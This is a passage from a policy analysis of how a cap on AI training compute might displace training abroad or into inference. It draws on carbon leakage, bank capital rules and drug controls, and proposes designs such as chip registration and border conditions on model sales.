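The market formula gives a rough estimate of how much training would move abroad. By Epoch AI's estimate of each country's share of AI computing power, a cap in the United States alone would leave 28% outside, and a joint cap with China would leave 18%. If the demand elasticity is 0.5 in absolute value, L is:

| Who adopts the cap | Outside supply elasticity of 0.2 | Outside supply elasticity of 2 |
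| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 10% | 53% |
| United States and China | 7% | 42% |

Nobody has measured either elasticity for training runs. The low supply elasticity describes countries that can't get many more chips, and the high one describes countries that can buy or rent them freely. That difference matters far more than whether China joins, so controlling chip exports may limit relocation more than getting another country to sign.

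The formula treats computing power as interchangeable, which understates China's importance. Chinese companies already train models close to the frontier, while most of the other 18% is in countries with no comparable developer. The formula also can't predict a spillover benefit, which a national cap might have. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to distill and fewer advances to steal.

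Relocation and inference also overlap. If 53% of planned runs moved abroad, only the other 47% would need extra inference. If that inference recovered 31% of each remaining run, total displacement would be about two thirds. Adding the two rates would overstate it as 84%.

### What Anthropic's delay can tell us

A recent decision by Anthropic resembles a very short cap. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the main training run) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months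 apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect the next day. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland considers this estimate slightly too low.

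The estimate is so low mainly because research continued. While the run is delayed, researchers can improve the methods and data it will use. At threefold progress a year, six weeks of work reduces the compute needed for a given result by about 12%. The company still loses some time with a better model, including the help that model would have given its researchers.

The same group's model gives much longer delays for measures that restrict research directly:

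| Measure | Milestone | Modeled delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Cap of 15% on the share of compute for improving models | Rapid acceleration of AI progress | About 1 year |

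Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence, and estimated a delay of 37 days from the 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. Both waits have limited effects because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates come from one forecasting model, so they aren't independent evidence for one another. The group also wants far stronger measures, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

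The figure of two to three days would be a poor forecast for a lasting international cap. Anthropic can still make its January run as large as it wants, so a full-size model will benefit from six weeks of better methods. Under a lasting cap, better methods could only improve models below the limit. Anthropic's competitors also kept training, whereas an international cap would limit them too. And Anthropic chose its own delay, so the case provides no evidence about evasion.

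Whitfill and colleagues' model is more relevant to a lasting limit. They measure capability by the length of software tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the tasks take a human. The growth rate of this length is proportional to the sum of the logarithmic growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. They used the model to study a general slowdown in compute, but it can also describe a cap. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, a cap would remove the compute term, leaving 44% of the earlier growth rate. Task length would then double about every 16 months instead of every seven.

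This assumes that developers' compute for experiments keeps growing as before. The model also rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without additional compute, which is the possibility that most worries the AI Futures Project.

Ending a cap can also lead to a burst of progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines "overhang" as the capability that developers could quickly add if allowed, and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses this risk for an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a set level but could continue post-training.

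Larsen and colleagues warn that unused discoveries would accumulate into an overhang, and that somebody could steal them or a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly. They also think it plausible that post-training existing pretrained models is enough to produce AI that can fully automate AI research, in which case even a strictly enforced cap on pretraining would not prevent that capability. They still support the idea, because an overhang does net damage only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

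### Where the comparison with other fields breaks down

Training runs should be easier to control than most of the activities in the older evidence. Colombia's coca growers are numerous and need only land and seeds, while a run of 10^26 FLOP takes thousands of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and a team that few companies have. The closest case in this respect is CFCs, because a few large companies made most of them.

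Failures to enforce a cap on training runs could do much more harm, however. A farmer whose crop escapes eradication still has to grow the next one on the same land, but a developer that completes one run above the cap can copy the model at almost no cost. In the 2010s, illegal production raised CFC-11 emissions by about 4% of their former peak, which did limited damage to the ozone layer. If 4% of prohibited training runs went ahead, the resulting models could spread worldwide.

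An average displacement rate can hide this risk. Suppose 20 developers would each have trained one model above the cap, and each has a 5% chance of doing so despite the cap. On average one run in 20 goes ahead, so L is 5% and the cap looks successful. But if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such run is 64%. With only five developers it is 23%, though L is still 5%. Having fewer developers therefore lowers the risk even if each is just as likely to evade the cap.

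Developers' chances of evading enforcement probably aren't independent, because one weakness in enforcement could help several of them. That makes it more likely that either none or several succeed.

A forecast should therefore report both the average rate and the chance of a single uncontrolled run. The average matters more when harm requires widespread use, and the chance of a single run matters more when one person could do great damage with one copy.

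### Predictions for each margin

These predictions are for a lasting cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run, with inspections, led by the United States and China and joined by most countries with large data centers. The probabilities are judgments from the evidence, not results of a model.

| Response | Prediction | Probability | Early sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs just below the cap | Within two years, most of the largest declared runs use at least 80% of the permitted compute | 90% | Applications for approval cluster just under the limit |
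| Inference and post-training | Within a year, leading developers give these a larger share of compute than they had planned before the cap | 85% | Longer reasoning per answer, and higher prices for the best answers |
| Early starts | Developers begin unusually many large runs between the announcement and the start date | 80% | Developers reserve chips earlier than planned |
| Relocation | Less than 10% of the prevented training moves to non-members within three years | 65% | Large chip orders and data center leases in non-member countries |
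| Undeclared runs | At least one developer secretly exceeds the cap within five years | 50% | Models that perform far better than their declared compute should allow |

The prediction about size is the safest, because bunching appears wherever people have a strong reason not to cross a limit, and crossing this one would be illegal. If the largest runs stayed well below the cap, something else, such as a lack of money or chips, would be limiting developers.

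Developers were already expanding inference in 2026, so an increase after the cap would not by itself be evidence of displacement. It has to be compared with what they planned before the cap. If they divide their compute as they had planned, the prediction is wrong. If the rule counts post-training toward the limit, most of the shift should be into inference.

Relocation depends on how many chips non-members can get. If 5% of the world's computing power stayed outside the agreement, the market formula would give relocation of between 2% and 17% for the two supply elasticities used above. For a cap in the United States alone, a range of 10% to 50% would be more reasonable. A rapid increase in chip deliveries to non-members would be a reason to raise either forecast, even if no one there had yet trained a large model.

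The prediction about undeclared runs is the least certain and the hardest to test. One confirmed case would settle it, but five years without a discovery could mean either that everyone complied or that inspectors missed a run. Estimates of chip smuggling have the same problem.

Comparing the capabilities of permitted models with those of a model trained with about 10^26 FLOP before the cap could test the forecast as a whole. If permitted models matched the earlier model in ordinary use within six months, the delays calculated above would be too long. If they still fell short after four years, either algorithms would have improved more slowly under the cap than even the 1.5-fold rate, or extra inference would have helped less than assumed.

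## How to design a limit that displaces less

A government that expects displacement can widen its rule to cover more countries, imports, substitutes or the inputs the activity needs. Each option has drawbacks. Most of the evidence comes from carbon pricing and banking.

### Bringing in more countries

The most direct way to prevent relocation is to apply the limit in more places. In the models that Chen and colleagues compared, covering ten more percentage points of the world's emissions lowers the leakage rate by about 4.7 points. Which countries join also matters. In one of those models, leakage through competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's climate policy, because China has a huge market and a lot of energy-intensive industry. Leakage through fuel prices depends more on whether fuel exporters join.

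The 4.7 points is an average, and the effect for an AI agreement could be quite different. With an outside supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5 in absolute value, the market formula for L, the displacement rate, implies that raising coverage from 72% to 82% of the world's AI computing power lowers L by 11 points. Going from 82% to 95% lowers it by another 25. Later members make more difference because outsiders can replace most of what a new member gives up when many of them remain.

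The main drawback is the time negotiations take. *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows* (Silva, 2026) reports that the EU and Switzerland began negotiating a link between their carbon markets in 2010 and completed it in 2020. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) rejects a global carbon pricing agreement as a solution to leakage, partly because it could not come soon enough. AI negotiators have even less time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the requirement would fall almost 60,000-fold during ten years of talks. It therefore makes sense to start with the few countries that have leading developers or many chips, and let others join later.

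### Charging for displaced activity at the border

The EU's older remedy for leakage was to give exposed factories free allowances. Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) cites an estimate that companies in 15 sectors made €26 to 46 billion in windfall profits from the system between 2008 and 2019. Industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector, which faced stricter rules.

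The EU is replacing free allowances with a carbon border adjustment, a charge on the emissions from making certain imported goods. Since January 2026 it has applied to cement, iron and steel, aluminum, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of emissions, at a price based on EU allowances. The first quarterly price was €75.36, according to CMS's *EU CBAM*. At that price, a tonne of steel that caused two tonnes of emissions would cost about €150 more once the charge applies in full in 2034. Importers have not paid anything yet, because certificates don't go on sale until February 2027. ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets, gives September 30, 2027 as the first deadline for handing them in.

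In the models, a border charge lowers leakage by about 8 percentage points, which would bring the average of 27% down to about 19%. The charge keeps foreign producers from undercutting European ones inside the EU, but it doesn't stop world fuel prices from falling when Europe burns less fuel, or help European companies that compete in other countries.

Another gap is goods made from the covered materials. A European manufacturer of steel parts now pays more for its steel, while a foreign rival can ship finished parts to Europe without paying the charge. In the Commission's model, 57 to 63% of the emissions cut in these downstream industries reappear abroad, and extending the charge to more of their products lowers that share to 18 to 26%.

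A high displacement rate can be a minor problem if the reduction it offsets is small, as it is here. The 63% comes from a cut of 2.61 million tonnes in the EU and a rise of 1.64 million elsewhere. The Commission expects the existing charge to reduce global emissions by about 38 million tonnes a year by 2030, and the extension to increase that reduction by less than one million.

On December 1, 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border charge to 417 more downstream products from 2028. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), a product qualifies if carbon makes up at least 5% of its cost, imports supply at least 10% of the EU market, and its production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These criteria keep the list manageable, since more than 2,400 products contain materials that the charge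 covers.

Early trade figures show a large shift in timing. In December, the month before the charge began, EU imports of iron and steel were 65% above the usual level for that month. In January, they were 27% below. If imports are normally similar in the two months, the January fall offset less than half of the December excess. Silva notes that steel tariffs and other trade measures may have contributed.

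For AI, the closest equivalent is a condition on sales. Countries in an agreement could refuse to let anyone sell access to a model unless its developer proves that the training stayed under the cap, wherever it took place. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign models sold in Europe, though it doesn't cap training. A company that moved abroad to train a larger model would then lose its customers in member countries. The EU's experience suggests where such a condition would fall short:

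| Gap in the EU's border charge | Equivalent for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Goods made from covered materials | Apps that run on a foreign model, or smaller models distilled from it |
| False declarations of emissions | False declarations of training compute |
| European exports | Members' developers competing abroad with larger models |
| Cheaper fuel for other countries | Cheaper chips for other countries, if capped developers buy fewer |

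A sales condition also has no effect on a government that trains a model for its own military, or on a developer that publishes its model for free. It protects companies that comply from unfair competition, but it can't prevent a dangerous model from existing.

### Reciprocity between regulators

Foreign banks' branches in Britain replaced about a third of the lending that British capital requirements removed, because they followed their home countries' rules. To close this gap, Basel III has other countries' regulators apply the same increase, up to 2.5 percentage points, to their own banks' lending in a country that raises its requirement to slow a lending boom. If Britain adds one point and a French bank has 30% of its lending in Britain, the French regulator raises that bank's overall requirement by 0.3 points.

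This removes much of the branches' advantage without requiring countries to agree on a single level of capital. But the matching is compulsory only up to 2.5 points, and it doesn't apply to investment funds or bond markets. Aiyar and colleagues argue that international cooperation is necessary, but they couldn't test how well this arrangement works because their data end in 2007, before it existed.

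A reciprocal AI limit could apply to a company's training runs wherever they happen. If the United States had a lower cap than Japan, an American company renting chips in Japan would have to follow the American cap, and Japanese inspectors would help enforce it. The American chip-rental rule of November 2026 already depends on where a customer's parent company is based, so regulators have some practice tracing subsidiaries to their parent companies.

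Applying the limit to everything a parent company owns isn't enough by itself. In Britain, branches also replaced loans from banks outside their own group. Similarly, a Japanese developer could take business from the American one, so Japan would also have to apply the lower cap to work done for American customers.

### Covering the substitutes

Regulators can also restrict likely substitutes, as China did when it banned whole families of synthetic opioids. The Commission's model suggests that they don't need to cover everything. In the model, the narrowest extension of the border charge reduced downstream leakage only somewhat, a middle option reduced it much more, and the widest option reduced it only slightly further.

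A training cap can cover post-training more easily than any other substitute, because post-training also changes a model's parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to those changes, with specific exceptions. The MIRI proposal's separate post-training limit would also cover older models.

Inference is much harder to cover. A regulator could limit the loop in which a model trains on its own best answers by counting the inference compute that produces training data, as the EU does. Counting the inference behind ordinary answers would affect everyone who uses AI. Most users would never notice a rule that applied only to single tasks above 10^20 FLOP, which is about 25 times what DeepSeek-R1 would use for a long task with 500 calls to the model. But a user could divide a large task into several smaller ones, and inspectors would need to know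 what people were asking to tell which requests belonged together. Such a limit is probably not worth the loss of privacy unless inference alone turns out to produce dangerous capabilities.

### Restricting a scarce input

A shortage of an input affects even producers the government doesn't know about, which may be why Chinese pressure on fentanyl's ingredients seems to have worked better than banning fentanyl itself. For climate policy, Chen and colleagues recommend measures on fuel supply, such as a tax on extraction, because a border charge doesn't affect fuel prices. They also cite the economist Bård Harstad's argument that countries with a climate policy should make foreign fuel supply less responsive to price, for example by buying foreign deposits and leaving them in the ground. When the buyers then restrict their own extraction, other countries have less fuel to replace it.

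Advanced chips are the scarce input for AI training, so a country that limits training at home could use export controls on those chips to keep much of it from moving abroad. But these controls also deny chips to hospitals and universities, and give other countries a reason to build their own chip industries.

Chip registration is a milder measure. Governments would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from the time it leaves the factory, but most owners could use their chips as they liked. Few companies make these chips, so a register should be fairly easy to start.

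Keeping the register complete would be harder. At 40% of full speed, about 3,200 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in three months. That is 0.016% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have sold. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for about 200 such runs at once. A register that misses even a tiny share of chips therefore can't rule out a secret run. The register would still help inspectors find large groups of chips and investigate ones that disappear.

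### Revising the limit on a schedule

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3×10^24 after one year and 10^24 after two to keep the permitted capability constant. A threshold for reporting duties may instead need to rise. Erben and colleagues think such thresholds work best when they identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the FLOP threshold that does this rises as developers train larger models.

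The EU's border charge exempts anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year. The Commission can change this threshold only if the new value would differ by more than 15 tonnes, and the change takes effect at the start of the next year. An AI agreement could similarly measure algorithmic progress each year and lower the cap only when the change is large enough to matter, so that companies could plan ahead. Bruegel argues that the EU carbon market works partly because companies expect its cap to keep tightening.

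Advance notice also gives developers time to rush training runs before the limit takes effect, as steel importers apparently rushed shipments in December 2025. A shorter notice period would reduce this but leave honest developers less time to adapt.

A falling cap eventually becomes impractical. After six years of threefold annual progress, it would be about 1.4×10^22 FLOP, close to the level where the MIRI proposal begins to require approval for training. By then, the rule would cover much ordinary research.

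### Testing capability as well as compute

Capability tests measure something closer to the target outcome than compute does, but nobody can run them until a model exists. By the time a test finds a dangerous capability, someone may already have stolen or copied the model. A regulator could sensibly use compute to decide which runs need permission, then test the models from those runs during training and again before release.

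A rule can combine a rough measure with a more accurate one, as the border charge does. An importer may declare a product's actual emissions, if an independent verifier confirms them, or accept a default value. A regulator could likewise let a developer train above the compute limit if tests and the training data showed that the model was suitable only for something harmless, such as weather forecasting.

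The conditions for using the more accurate measure must be realistic. Electricity importers had to meet five conditions to declare actual emissions, and only about 3% of their declarations during the trial period used actual emissions. Foreign power companies therefore had little reason to become cleaner. But if the conditions for an AI exemption are too easy to meet, developers will describe general models as specialized ones. Tests can also miss abilities that appear only after further training.

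### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that wider rules burden people who do nothing dangerous. S&P Global reports that importers received some of the key calculation rules for the border charge only in mid-December, days before they needed them. The usual reply is to exempt small users. GMK Center, a steel industry consultancy, reports that the 50-tonne threshold exempts 90% of importers. A training cap can also exempt most developers, since few come anywhere near 10^25 FLOP. This reply is weaker for chip registration and much weaker for limits on inference, which affect many more people.

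Critics also worry that a cap would concentrate power, because companies that trained large models before it began would keep them and officials would decide who gets exceptions. In one respect, though, a cap would spread power, because many more companies could afford to train the largest legal model than can afford to train a frontier model today. At DeepSeek-V3's reported cost, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $17 million in chip rental. Limits on the use of models that predate the cap would also reduce their owners' advantage. The officials' power is harder to limit. Published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain them, but any body that can stop a training run has considerable power.

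Verification would be intrusive, because inspectors would need information that companies and governments want to keep secret. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute, which inspectors could compare. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. The other uses the model's size and the amount of training data. For DeepSeek-V3, the second method gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The reported chip-hours would allow about 10^25 FLOP at full speed, so the two estimates agree if the chips ran at a third of their capacity, which is plausible. Neither calculation requires inspectors to copy the model. But comparing the estimates can only help check declared runs, and finding undeclared ones would still require inspections, power records or whistleblowers.

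Our biggest worry is that strict rules may deter countries from joining. Supporters of trade restrictions reply that these give outsiders a reason to join, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. The EU lets importers deduct carbon prices paid abroad from its carbon border charge (CBAM), so a foreign government that introduces a carbon price can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Carbon Pulse's *Seven takeaways from the EU Commission’s review of CBAM’s two-year transition* (2025) reports that the Commission found the charge has encouraged more countries to pursue carbon pricing. However, the Commission was judging its own policy. IEEP's *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track?* (2026) reports that other countries increasingly see the charge as protectionism.

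Even willing partners can disagree about the terms. Britain plans to exempt EU steel from its border charge a year before the EU exempts British steel. *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM exemption for EU steel* (Haas, 2026) reports that the British industry wants the decision reversed.

How strict an AI agreement can be without causing much relocation depends largely on whether outsiders can easily get more chips. Suppose tougher rules reduce the agreement's coverage from 95% to 82% of computing power. If outsiders can't easily get more chips, the market formula predicts that relocation will rise from about 2% to 7%. If they can, it predicts a rise from 17% to 42%. Negotiators who can't control chip supplies should therefore be more willing to give up secondary rules, such as limits on inference, to keep more countries in the agreement. They should be most reluctant to lose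 a country that already has developers near the frontier, because the formula counts only the country's chips and not its developers.
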